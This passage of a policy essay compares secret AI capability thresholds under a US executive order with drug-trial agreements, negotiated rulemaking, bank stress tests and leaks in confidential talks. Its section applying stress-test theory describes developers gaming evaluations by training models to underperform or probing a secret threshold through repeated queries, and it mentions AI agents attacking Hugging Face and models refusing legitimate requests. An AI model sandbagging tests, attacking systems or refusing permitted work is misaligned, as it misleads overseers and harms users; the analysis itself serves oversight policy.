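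*Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer et al., 2015) examined 232 applications from 2008 to 2012. Companies that had asked for advice won approval only slightly more often (74%) than those that had not (70%). Following the advice was associated with a much larger difference. Hofer and colleagues could check whether companies had followed it in 118 cases, on three points: the main result to be measured, the treatment used for comparison and the statistical method.

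| The company's plan when it asked for advice | Final trial | Applications | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | In line with the advice | 38 | 32 (84%) |
| Not acceptable | Changed in line with the advice | 50 | 43 (86%) |
| Not acceptable | Still not in line with the advice | 29 | 12 (41%) |

In the one remaining case, a company with an acceptable plan changed its main measure and still won approval. Applications that followed the advice also took less time to assess, averaging 367 days compared with 428, and drew about half as many major objections.

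Stronger companies may be better both at following advice and at developing drugs that work, so the advice itself may not have doubled a company's chances. In an invented example, suppose the advice is useless and there are 100 strong companies, which succeed 90% of the time, and 100 weak ones, which succeed 40% of the time. Eighty of the strong companies and 20 of the weak ones follow the advice. Of the 100 companies that follow it, 72 strong and 8 weak ones succeed, or 80%. Of the 100 that don't, 18 strong and 32 weak ones succeed, or 50%. The advice appears to raise the success rate from 50% to 80% only because strong companies are more likely to follow it.

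Regnström (2017), in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews*, reports that larger companies ask for advice more often and follow it more closely. In applications decided between 2004 and 2007, 84% of the large companies that received advice had followed it, compared with 25% of the small ones. Following the advice still predicted approval after adjustment for company size, but the estimate was very imprecise, ranging from a doubling of the odds of approval to a hundredfold increase. Size is also only a rough guide to how good a company is, so the adjustment may not fully account for differences in quality.

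Selection can also make advice look less useful than it was. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs in the European Union* found that 18 of 96 applicants had never asked for advice, and that most of their products were not new in their class. Companies with such products could copy the trials of earlier drugs, so they probably needed advice less.

The comparison among companies that started with unacceptable plans is more persuasive, since all of them had a problem to fix, but a company with a promising drug still has more reason to pay for a better trial. All these figures are also somewhat circular, because the committee that adopts the advice later judges the application. A company that follows the advice is partly meeting the committee's own stated preferences, so approval shows that the committee was consistent but not that its standard was good.

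Whether private standards last depends on how consistently regulators apply them, and the European record is encouraging. Only 13 of the 88 drug applications that followed the European Medicines Agency's advice failed, so the agency can have gone back on its advice in at most 15% of these cases. The share is probably far lower, because some of the drugs that failed must have performed badly.

### When advisers judge their own advice

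A standard can also last because the people who set it don't want to admit a mistake. The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, investigated this risk on her own initiative and published her conclusions in July 2019.

Two experts, called coordinators, lead the work on each request for advice. When the company later applies for approval, two lead experts, called rapporteurs, assess the evidence and draft reports for the committee. The same person could do both jobs, and the European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* records that this happened in about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018. In one case each year, both rapporteurs had also been coordinators for the same medicine.

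The EMA replied that experts in some fields are scarce, that its advice is not binding and that large groups make the final decisions. National regulators and drug companies mostly agreed, adding that using the same experts kept the agency consistent. Academics and campaign groups feared that advisers would feel bound by their earlier advice even if the evidence changed.

O'Reilly accepted that the agency needed the best experts it could get, but thought people would naturally be reluctant to abandon advice they had given. She did not find that this had distorted any particular decision. She asked the EMA to separate the two jobs as far as possible and to make sure at least one rapporteur had played no prominent part in the advice. If it couldn't separate them, it should publish the reasons. Once a medicine was authorised, she also wanted the EMA to publish a log of its earlier contacts with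 the company, including the experts' names.

The inquiry also exposed a disagreement about secrecy. Companies said that publishing advice before a drug was approved would reveal their plans to competitors and discourage them from asking for it. In 2019, as a compromise, the EMA began adding a summary of the topics discussed to its public report on each medicine, which gave outsiders something to check without exposing drugs still in development. The independent drug bulletin Prescrire International had gone much further in *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018), arguing that a public regulator should set trial standards in detailed public guidelines, as the FDA later did for COVID-19 vaccines. Such guidelines treat every company alike, but they can't easily deal with a drug too new for existing rules to cover.

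### Rules drafted by the people they affect

Drug agreements have two parties, but negotiated rule-making, which American agencies have used since the early 1980s, shows what happens to a deal among many. An agency invites companies, trade associations, campaign groups and others to draft a regulation together. If they reach a consensus, the agency usually publishes the agreed draft as its proposal, and the public can then comment. Supporters expected the method to save time and prevent lawsuits, because the likely opponents would already have agreed.

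The record of these committees is relevant to whether a bargain among insiders lasts once everyone else has a say. It is not direct evidence about secrecy, because the committees had to meet in public.

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) studied all 35 regulations that federal agencies had completed this way by the end of 1996. They took an average of 835 days. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days, and the slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528. One party walked out of the pesticide talks, which never reached full consensus.

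Coglianese found that the twelve negotiated rules the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had completed took an average of 1,013 days, compared with 1,108 for the agency's other substantial rules. An earlier study had found that negotiation saved eleven months, but it included only four negotiated rules. Coglianese thought differences in how the two studies measured time could account for the saving of about three months that he found.

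Coglianese found that opponents had challenged six of the EPA's twelve negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for its rules in general. He suggested that formal negotiation can give people more to fight about, since they can also argue over what the committee agreed and whether the agency kept to it. Twelve rules are too few to establish the rate precisely. If they were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. But they do show that consensus did not reliably prevent lawsuits.

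Philip Harter, a lawyer who had promoted negotiated rulemaking since 1982, called these findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He first objected to how Coglianese measured time, saying that early official notices made negotiations look longer than they were. Coglianese replied that he had started the clock only when an agency announced its plan to negotiate. In a fuller reply in 2000, Harter argued that the study included rules on which the committee had never reached consensus, and treated minor legal disputes as real challenges to a negotiated text. He also maintained that negotiation produced better rules. Coglianese (2001) answered in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that Harter had no credible evidence for this.

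Harter's point about consensus matters here because a deal that one party has already abandoned is little evidence of how long real agreements last. But an agency can't know in advance which talks will succeed, so someone deciding whether to negotiate should count the failed talks too.

Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin surveyed people who had taken part in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied, said they had learned more and thought better of the resulting rule. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, by Freeman and Langbein, uses the survey to argue that negotiation makes rules more acceptable to the people who help write them. That is a benefit, but people who have spent months on a compromise have reason to think well of it, and the survey didn't include those who were left out.

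A 1996 court case shows a limit on what an agency can promise in such talks. Companies that manage student loans said an Education Department official had promised that the department would follow any consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. The department then proposed different terms. Judge Richard Posner refused to enforce the promise, partly because public comments would be pointless if the agency had already bound itself to the industry. The FDA, by contrast, can bind itself to an agreement about a drug trial because Congress passed a law allowing it to.

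### Which of these conditions AI thresholds meet

The drug agreements lasted mainly because they bound both sides. A company couldn't sell its drug for the new use without the FDA's approval, and the FDA couldn't drop the agreed standard without a scientific reason. Executive Order 14409 binds neither side, since a developer can leave the review scheme and the government can change the classified cyber threshold without developers' consent. SB 53 partly fills this gap, because California could penalise a developer for breaking a privately agreed threshold that it had written into its published framework, at least until the developer revised that framework.

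Drug companies and regulators also agreed on the standard before they saw the results, when neither knew which side it would favour. AI developers and governments could do the same by settling a threshold before the next model finishes training. They would find it harder to define what the agreement covered, because developers frequently update their models and give them new tools, whereas Vascepa was the same substance in 2013 as in 2009. The FDA is no longer bound by its agreement when a company departs from the agreed plan. A similar rule for AI would end an agreement with almost every new version, so the parties would have to specify which changes require a new test.

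The weakest part of an agreed threshold is the test it relies on, because AI tests are surrogates, much as triglycerides were. A high score on a hacking test matters because it suggests that a model could help someone cause serious damage. The FDA could insist on the REDUCE-IT trial to check its surrogate, but nobody can run a trial to see whether a model causes mass casualties. The parties would have to rely on less direct checks, such as experts' attacks on realistic systems and records of misuse after release. If those records contradict the tests, someone needs the authority to change the threshold.

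Agreed measures would need replacing much more often in AI than in medicine. The ANCHOR agreement lasted almost 52 months before new evidence ended it. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would grow nearly 90-fold over the same period as the ANCHOR agreement. The FDA can treat withdrawal as a rare emergency because medical knowledge usually changes slowly. Developers and governments should expect to replace their AI measure within months and agree on the process at the outset, including who can call for a change, what evidence is enough and how quickly the other side must respond.

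Developers and governments would also need a rule for the period between one threshold and the next. When the FDA withdrew from the ANCHOR agreement, the new use of Vascepa remained unapproved. In the United States and Britain, a developer doesn't normally need permission to release a model, so if a voluntary agreement collapsed, the developer could go ahead with a release. A government that wants to prevent this has to provide for it in the agreement, for example by keeping the old safeguards in force until both sides accept a new threshold.

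O'Reilly's concern also applies here. UK AISI may well have been right in 2025 that OpenAI's protections against biological misuse had become stronger, but it was assessing defences it had helped to improve. If its testers also help a developer choose a threshold, a team that took no part in that choice should judge whether a model has crossed it. Governments may find that difficult for the reason the EMA gave, since few people outside the companies have the skills to do either job.

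## Keeping the agreed threshold secret

A drug company that agrees a trial design with the FDA knows what result it has to achieve, even if its competitors don't. Developers in the American review scheme have less certainty, because officials will share the classified threshold with them only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Governments and developers can keep three things secret: their talks, the threshold they agree on, and the test items (the specific hacking tasks or questions a model has to attempt). They can publish any one of these without the others, and the reasons for secrecy differ for each.

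### What each kind of secrecy protects

Secret talks let negotiators admit weaknesses and make concessions without losing face. They have gained most of that benefit by the time they reach a deal, so it is a poor reason for keeping the deal secret.

Test items need to stay secret while the test is in use, because developers could otherwise train their models on them and foreign governments could learn from them. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, published by Tech Policy Press, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the US government can detect.

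The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. If the government announced that it would review any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, criminals would not learn how to break in, and developers would not learn which network the testers planned to use. Publishing a threshold could still reveal sensitive information if officials had based it on a known weakness in, say, a military system. A developer might also keep its model's capabilities just below a published threshold. The government wants this if the threshold is in the right place, but it is a problem if the test misses part of what the model can do.

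Executive Order 14409 doesn't classify the framework, the procedural text that explains how a developer submits a model and who else gets early access. In August, a White House official appeared to accept that the text was unclassified, but told Axios this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". After the pro-democracy group Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, the government found 30 records and, on October 30, withheld them all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31.

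One of the government's grounds was the act's national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. This ground is hard to reconcile with the official's remark, unless the government classified some of the text later or the official spoke imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

### Leitner and Williams's model of secret stress tests

Bank regulators have argued about secret tests for years. In a stress test, a regulator imagines a severe recession, uses a statistical model to project a bank's losses, and checks whether the bank would still have enough capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses mathematically whether the regulator should show banks its model.

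In their analysis, banks game the test when the regulator reveals its model. For instance, a bank that knows the regulator underestimates losses on office buildings can lend heavily to property developers and pass the test while taking more risk than the regulator intended. Secrecy makes this harder but can make banks too cautious. A bank that can't predict how the regulator will treat a loan may refuse to make it, even when the loan would benefit society.

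A simplified example shows how the caution arises. A bank is considering a set of useful loans that will earn it $10 million if it passes the test and cost it $30 million if it fails. It hasn't seen the regulator's model and guesses that it has a 70% chance of passing. Its expected result is:

0.7 × $10 million − 0.3 × $30 million = −$2 million

The bank therefore doesn't lend. The regulator could get it to lend without revealing anything by making the test easier. If the chance of passing rose to 80%, the bank would expect to gain $2 million (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) and would make the loans. But an easier test also lets through some banks that should fail.

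Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best even when the regulator can adjust the difficulty in this way. This can happen when capital shortfalls are not very costly, which makes sense because gaming then does less damage. It can also happen when banks have a strong appetite for risk. In the example, a bank that expected to earn $40 million from passing would go ahead at 70% odds, with an expected gain of $19 million. Secrecy would hardly restrain it, so the regulator would give up less by disclosing.

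The regulator can reveal its model in some cases and conceal it in others. Leitner and Williams find that, within a simple class of disclosure rules, the best is a cutoff: the regulator reveals its model if the model falls on one side and conceals it otherwise. More complicated rules can do better.

### The Federal Reserve's move towards publication

The Federal Reserve, which runs the main American stress tests, used to favour secrecy. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed gave only a broad description of its models until 2018. In 2019, it began to provide more information about certain equations and key variables, and to show how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still didn't reveal the models fully. It feared that banks would change their results without reducing their risks, and that they would all buy the assets that did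 best in the models, leaving the whole system exposed to the same shock.

Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the Federal Reserve was in effect setting capital requirements through models the public had never been able to comment on. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish comprehensive documentation of the models and to invite comments on the yearly recession scenarios and any major change to the models. It said this would make it more accountable to the public and that outside scrutiny might improve the tests. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposals because he thought they would weaken the tests.

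A secret model can be wrong for years without outsiders noticing. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec used data from the 2008 financial crisis to show how inaccurate and confidential models could lead to a costly misallocation of banks' resources. He noted that independent researchers can't check how well the models perform because regulators keep the details confidential.

Throughout this argument, banks knew the minimum capital ratio required of them, but the Federal Reserve withheld its method of calculating losses. The American AI scheme keeps both the method and the threshold secret, so it is more secretive than the stress tests were before 2019.

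### Applying the stress-test model to AI developers

A developer can game a test by training its model to do badly on the relevant tasks, or by removing just enough capability to pass while leaving related capabilities in place. It can also be too cautious, delaying a useful model or making it refuse legitimate work. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated August 3, five Democratic senators warned that unpredictable restrictions could lead developers to delay releases and customers to adopt Chinese models. They also described how Hugging Face, while OpenAI's agents were attacking it, had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many requests. Those refusals came before the government had finished its threshold, so the threshold's secrecy can't have caused them, but they show that caution can hinder legitimate work.

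Leitner and Williams's two examples imply opposite policies for AI. A model that wrongly escaped review could do enormous harm, which favours secrecy. But developers racing each other to release models are very willing to take risks, which favours some disclosure.

A developer that crosses the American threshold officially only has to give the government up to 30 days of early access, which alone shouldn't make anyone very cautious. But after Commerce used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline in June, developers may reasonably fear a much larger penalty.

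The bigger difference from the banking model is who gets the information. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies. Hickok expects participating companies, but not the public, to learn how the companies' models score. If the threshold were a single score on a 100-point scale, and a developer could choose which models to submit, each yes-or-no answer could halve the range of possible thresholds. Seven answers would be enough to find the threshold, because 2⁷ is 128. In practice, the NSA may weigh several kinds of evidence. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials asked for models close to launch instead of early versions, which would limit this kind of probing.

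Keeping the threshold secret from the public does little to prevent gaming, because the large developers that take part in the talks will learn the most about it and have the most opportunity to game it. The secrecy mainly affects outsiders such as researchers and journalists, who couldn't game the threshold anyway. Keeping test items from developers is much more effective.

### Objections to the American arrangement

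Under Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation, a science policy research group, objects that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. Many regulators, including the FDA, also both set and apply a standard, but the FDA often consults outside experts at public meetings and companies can appeal to more senior officials, neither of which the order provides for.

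Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies the White House didn't invite to its August briefing won't volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Gold (2026) found in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their conversations. Models with openly downloadable weights are exempt for now, but officials told companies that this could change, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Nolan describes a fear among open-source companies that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Invited companies were also left with some uncertainty, since someone familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", both reportedly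 part of the test for coverage.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was heading for a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Thierer and most safety groups both want to see the rules, though he objects to hidden government power over companies and they worry that companies will escape effective control.

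Early access is valuable as well. A bank or security firm that receives a powerful hacking model weeks before its rivals has a head start on finding and fixing its own weaknesses. Hickok objects that an intelligence agency will help decide who gets this advantage, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing these "trusted partners". The government's October reply to Protect Democracy gives a clue about how they are chosen. Bot Mutiny reports that officials withheld 28 messages, nearly all emails to AI developers, because the partners named in them came from confidential customer lists. If developers' customers are the main candidates, a hospital or utility that doesn't already buy from a leading developer may have little chance of being chosen. Outsiders can't rule out favouritism, though this evidence doesn't prove it.

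Secrecy would also make errors in the threshold or the tests hard to find. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) compares the government's silence with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published an analysis of roughly 1,300 records of the agents' activity. Protect Democracy argues that the people now working on defences can't tell whether the government tests for the same failure. By contrast, people could see why California's law had missed the attack, because its definitions were public.

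### What critics asked the White House to publish

The demands are for partial disclosure. In its complaint, Protect Democracy asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the criteria for granting or withholding access. It explicitly leaves out the classified benchmarks and thresholds. ARI and the 27 other organisations that wrote to President Trump in September wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that he might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. R Street signed, along with the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen.

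Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute took a similar position. He told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. The five senators went further and asked for the public standards officials use to decide that a model is too dangerous. That is close to asking for the threshold itself, though they would have accepted a classified annex to the answer.

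In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the September letter, compares AI with banking, where outside auditors understand how regulators define violations. The comparison is inexact, because in stress tests banks knew the capital rules for years without knowing the models that applied them. But the comparison still supports publishing the rules, which is all the coalition asked for.

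### The administration's reply

The White House has only partly defended its approach in public. The official who spoke to Axios in August said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which answers part of the complaint about exclusion. Mitchell's sources said the document was secret for national security reasons and because it was still evolving. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* adds that the White House considers parts of the evaluation legitimately secret. When CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, officials had not responded to repeated requests for comment.

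National security is a sound reason to keep test items secret, and perhaps some details of the threshold. An explanation of who may apply, and how, seems less likely to help an enemy. It is also normal for governments to publish documents that are still changing. The experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice released three drafts and revised them.

The government gave its fullest legal explanation in its October letter to Protect Democracy. It said disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", and also claimed protection for commercial secrets, internal deliberations and legal advice. Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to withhold customer lists, but not the criteria officials apply to them.

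An opinion article, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, defends the administration on other grounds. It concedes that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but argues that the science of AI safety is too young to have produced much of a standard to hide. In its view, the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, some of which it may want for its own cyber operations and would keep private anyway. If that is right, the framework is a poor substitute for a safety threshold, and the public has more reason to know what officials are testing for.

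### What companies disclose when a regulator stays silent

When a government keeps its results secret, the public depends on the company's account. CBS News notes that neither the administration nor developers have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Government testers are also disclosing less. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd responded to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models by asking the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible" (U.S. Senate letter, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers.

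A 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ measured how much companies leave out when they announce that the FDA has declined to approve a drug. The FDA explains each such decision to the company in a "complete response letter". For decades, it kept these letters confidential, so investors and doctors mostly learned of them from company press releases. For the study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who could read the letters, examined 61 from August 2008 to June 2013 and checked whether each statement about a drug's deficiencies also appeared in the company's announcement.

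| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters for which the company issued no press release | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Letters for which the press release matched none of the FDA's statements | 13 of 61 (21%) |
| FDA statements that appeared in a press release | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy that appeared | 30 of 191 (16%) |
| Statements about safety that appeared | 22 of 150 (15%) |
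| Requests for a new clinical trial that the company disclosed | 19 of 32 (59%) |

Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

A press release is much shorter than a regulator's letter, so nobody should expect it to repeat all 687 statements. Leaving out deaths and clinical trials is harder to excuse. Many of these companies also owed their investors accurate information, which should have made them more forthcoming than a developer describing a voluntary review.

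The FDA eventually stopped relying on companies. In July 2025, it published more than 200 of the letters, most of them about drugs it had since approved, and cited the BMJ study as a reason. In September, it released 89 more, including letters about drugs it hadn't approved, and said it would publish future letters promptly after sending them. It removes trade secrets and personal information before publication. A government could likewise publish the main conclusions of its AI reviews and remove anything that would help an attacker.

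### Designs between secrecy and publication

Several arrangements would protect the test items while giving outsiders more information than they have now.

| Design | Objections it meets | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the threshold but not the test items | Uninvited firms can't know the rules | Errors in the tests, choice of partners |
| Give outside assessors security clearance | One agency sets and applies the standard, errors go unseen | Uninvited firms and the public still can't see the rules |
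| Give legislators unclassified summaries | Favouritism and errors escape oversight | Firms learn little unless the summaries are public |
| Release records after a fixed delay | Errors and favouritism stay hidden for good | The information comes too late for current decisions |

OpenAI already works in roughly the first way, with a public Critical threshold and tests that it can replace. A government could similarly announce that it will review any model that breaks into a simulated company network unaided, while keeping the network's design secret. Developers not invited to the talks could then estimate whether their models qualified for review, and experts could argue that the threshold was too high. Both groups would still have to trust the government's tests and its choice of partners.

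Cleared assessors would check the part that has to stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving this job to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and government contracts, and because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would address the worry about favouritism.

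The federation admits that assessors would add time and cost, and time is scarce in a 30-day review. A more serious weakness is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors, so they would be independent of developers but less so of the agency whose work they were checking. The five senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and in what capacity, but didn't name any. Six companies promised to hire auditors by the end of December, but as CNA describes it, those auditors will monitor the safety of the companies' models, not the quality of the government's threshold.

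Summaries for legislators would be the easiest to introduce. Hickok criticises the order for requiring no unclassified reports to Congress and giving no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for legislators. A useful summary could state how many models officials reviewed, how many crossed the threshold, how long each review took and how officials chose the partners, without describing any tests. Because the agency would be reporting on itself, auditors would need to see the classified records behind the numbers. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days of their letter's receipt. Two months after they wrote, two Democratic senators were still seeking information about industry's influence on the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

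Publishing after a fixed delay works best for records that become less sensitive with age. The Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after five years, but AI tests go out of date much sooner. At the pace UK AISI estimated in 2025, models would handle cyber tasks eight times as long after two years, and few of the original test items would still be worth protecting, except those based on unfixed flaws. Protect Democracy argues that information about the framework can become stale within weeks, as each new model passes through review, so publishing even one year later would be too late to help a company decide whether to take part. Researchers could still compare the government's decisions with what the models later did, and officials who expected that comparison would have a reason to record why they cleared each model.

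## What leaks do to confidential talks

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure, unlike an official publication or an approved briefing. A government that publishes its records after a fixed delay decides what to release and when, but a leaker takes that decision away, often while the talks are still going on. News readers often can't tell leaks from approved briefings, because sources for both ask reporters not to name them.

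A participant who is losing an argument in confidential talks may leak to force a different outcome. Negotiators whose offers become public may lose standing with their own supporters. People who fear another leak share less information, and organisers invite fewer people. Outsiders who learn from a newspaper that they were left out of the talks may reject the result, even if they could have accepted its terms.

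### Why insiders leak

In a survey Martin Linsky published in 1986, 42% of around 500 current and former US federal officials said they had at some point felt it appropriate to leak to the press. Their most common reasons were to counter false or misleading information (78%), gain attention for an issue or policy option (73%) and build support outside government (64%). Officials may have been slower to admit to less respectable reasons. The legal scholar David Pozen's list of motives also includes settling grudges, pleasing a reporter and feeling important.

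The economist Annette Vissing-Jorgensen argues in *Central Banking with Many Voices* (2020) that Federal Reserve officials often leak to gain an advantage in policy disagreements. Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman in the early 1980s, warned colleagues that leaking could spread, because people who think someone else is leaking want to get their own story out too.

Evidence from the euro area is similar. In *Central Bank Communication by the Economics of Public Policy Leaks*, Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder collected anonymous leaks about monetary policy from newswire reports and found that many probably came from individual insiders with minority opinions. Members who expect to win the argument in private have less reason to break confidentiality.

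### Vissing-Jorgensen's model

In Vissing-Jorgensen's model, one committee member, the dove, wants a lower interest rate than another, the hawk. If neither talks to the press, they settle on the average of the rates they prefer on the day of the meeting.

Before the meeting, either can leak selected facts that make the committee seem closer to their own view. A hawk might reveal that the internal growth forecast is high, for instance. Financial markets then form an expectation, and the committee will look erratic if it does something else. It compromises between what its members now want and what markets expect:

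rate = (1 − *w*) × members' average on the day + *w* × the rate markets expect

The weight *w* is larger when members care more about looking consistent.

Suppose the dove wants 3%, the hawk wants 5% and *w* is one half. Without leaks, the committee would set 4%. If only the dove leaks and persuades markets that the members' average is 3%, the committee sets 3.5% (½ × 4 + ½ × 3). The hawk can cancel this by leaking in the other direction, after which markets work out that the average is 4%.

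The leaks then make it harder for the committee to respond to news, even though they seem to have changed nothing. If bad economic news makes both members want a rate half a point lower, they set 3.75% (½ × 3.5 + ½ × 4) instead of the 3.5% they would have set without leaks.

The model compares outcomes by each member's loss, which grows with the square of the distance between the final rate and the rate that member wants. If anyone has leaked, both members also lose when the final rate differs from what markets expect. The table gives the average losses in this example if news is equally likely to move both members' preferred rates up or down by half a point.

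| Who leaks | Dove's loss | Hawk's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Only the dove | 0.625 | 2.625 |
| Only the hawk | 2.625 | 0.625 |
| Both | 1.125 | 1.125 |

Each member does better by leaking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both leak than if neither does. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and it helps explain why appeals to members' good sense rarely stop leaks.

The result holds only when the members' disagreement is large relative to the news likely to arrive before the decision, and when they have enough facts they can release selectively to mislead. If a lot of news is still to come, both members want to stay free to react to it and may keep quiet. In talks over an AI threshold, this would make leaks most likely near the end, when the test results are in but the parties still disagree.

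The model also assumes that both members are equally good at influencing markets. Vissing-Jorgensen suggests that one side may know more, be more willing to break the rules, or gain a lasting advantage by leaking first. A developer will usually know more about its own AI model than officials do, so officials might not be able to cancel out its leaks.

How well the model fits AI depends mostly on *w*. No financial market sets a price on the US government's next safety threshold. The White House cut its early-access window from 90 days to 30 after the press had reported the longer figure, so *w* seems to have been small in that case.

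### Smaller meetings and fewer written records

Vissing-Jorgensen found 114 documents from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, dated 1948 to 2013, that discuss leaks. Of these, 64 discuss recent leaks or possible leaks. She knows of only one policymaker who resigned over a leak. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, left in 2017 after admitting his part in a 2012 leak of confidential information to the research firm Medley Global Advisors. With so little chance of getting caught, the threat of punishment can't have deterred many people.

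Officials respond to leaks by restricting the talks. In Linsky's survey, 74% of officials said they worried about leaks. Of these, 77% (57% of all officials surveyed) had responded by limiting the number of people involved in decisions, and 75% by putting less in writing. In July 1983, Volcker restricted the policy discussion at Federal Reserve meetings to committee members, though he had conceded a year earlier that this could not stop leaks by the members themselves.

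Smaller meetings are a serious problem for threshold talks because the people easiest to exclude are often technical staff, who may be the only ones able to explain what a test result means. If officials also write less down, later reviewers won't be able to tell why the officials chose a particular threshold.

Leaks may also make the remaining members speak less freely. Alan Greenspan told his colleagues in 1989 that if leakers kept disclosing their discussions, "we're all going to start to shut down". He was describing a fear, and the Federal Reserve's records can't show what members decided not to say.

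### Castle and Pelc's study of trade talks

Governments negotiate trade agreements often and in similar ways, so researchers can compare many leaks. In *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations*, Castle and Pelc (2019) assembled data on 120 leaks from 2006 to 2015 and found that leaks were becoming more common. They wanted to know whether leakers were pushing negotiators to promise more or trying to take back promises already made.

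Most leaks seemed to be defensive, serving people who wanted to limit their commitments. The majority appeared to come from the European Union. Leaks were more common when the average EU political party was more opposed to economic liberalisation, which fits a defensive motive. This evidence about motives is indirect, because leakers rarely identify themselves.

The leaks also clustered around new kinds of legal provision. Talks on AI thresholds may therefore be especially prone to leaks, since nearly every provision is new. If the pattern carries over, the most likely leaker is someone who thinks their own side is promising too much, such as an official opposed to regulation or a company employee opposed to a pause. A safety advocate might leak a threshold they consider too weak, but Castle and Pelc's results suggest that leaks meant to strengthen commitments are less common.

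Castle and Pelc also examined officials' internal messages and media coverage after a leak from trade talks between Canada and the EU. They found the same text attracted more negative coverage when it was leaked than when governments officially released it. Readers may assume governments keep a text secret because they have something to hide, and a leaker can choose a sympathetic reporter. When governments publish a text themselves, they can explain it at the same time.

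In August 2014, a German public broadcaster put the text of the Canada–EU trade agreement online. The law professor Michael Geist (2016) obtained documents showing that Canadian officials scrambled internally to respond while publicly refusing to comment on leaks.

That leak may have helped opponents of the agreement, but European objections to its rules for disputes between investors and governments had already put the agreement in jeopardy by July. The two sides later replaced those rules with a standing investment court and signed the agreement in October 2016. Castle and Pelc offer evidence that leaks shift public debate, a more modest effect than changing a treaty.

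### How protecting secrets brings in more information

The risk of a leak can stop a government from sharing what it knows, even if nobody leaks. A government that discovers another country's secret nuclear site may say nothing, because revealing the discovery could expose a spy or show how good its satellites are. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international body can solve this problem if it can analyse and act on the intelligence while keeping the details secret.

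Carnegie and Carson tested the idea with new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, became better at protecting intelligence, its member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The IAEA also gained wider inspection rights from 1997, so better secrecy may not account for the whole decline.

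In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson extend the argument to commercially sensitive information, which makes it relevant to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers unreleased safeguards, internal documents and models with their protections removed. They would probably share less with a body that had leaked such material. But a country that supplies secret intelligence to a body also gains influence over it by choosing what to pass on. A developer could likewise influence a government's threshold by choosing what to share.

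### The Danish text at Copenhagen

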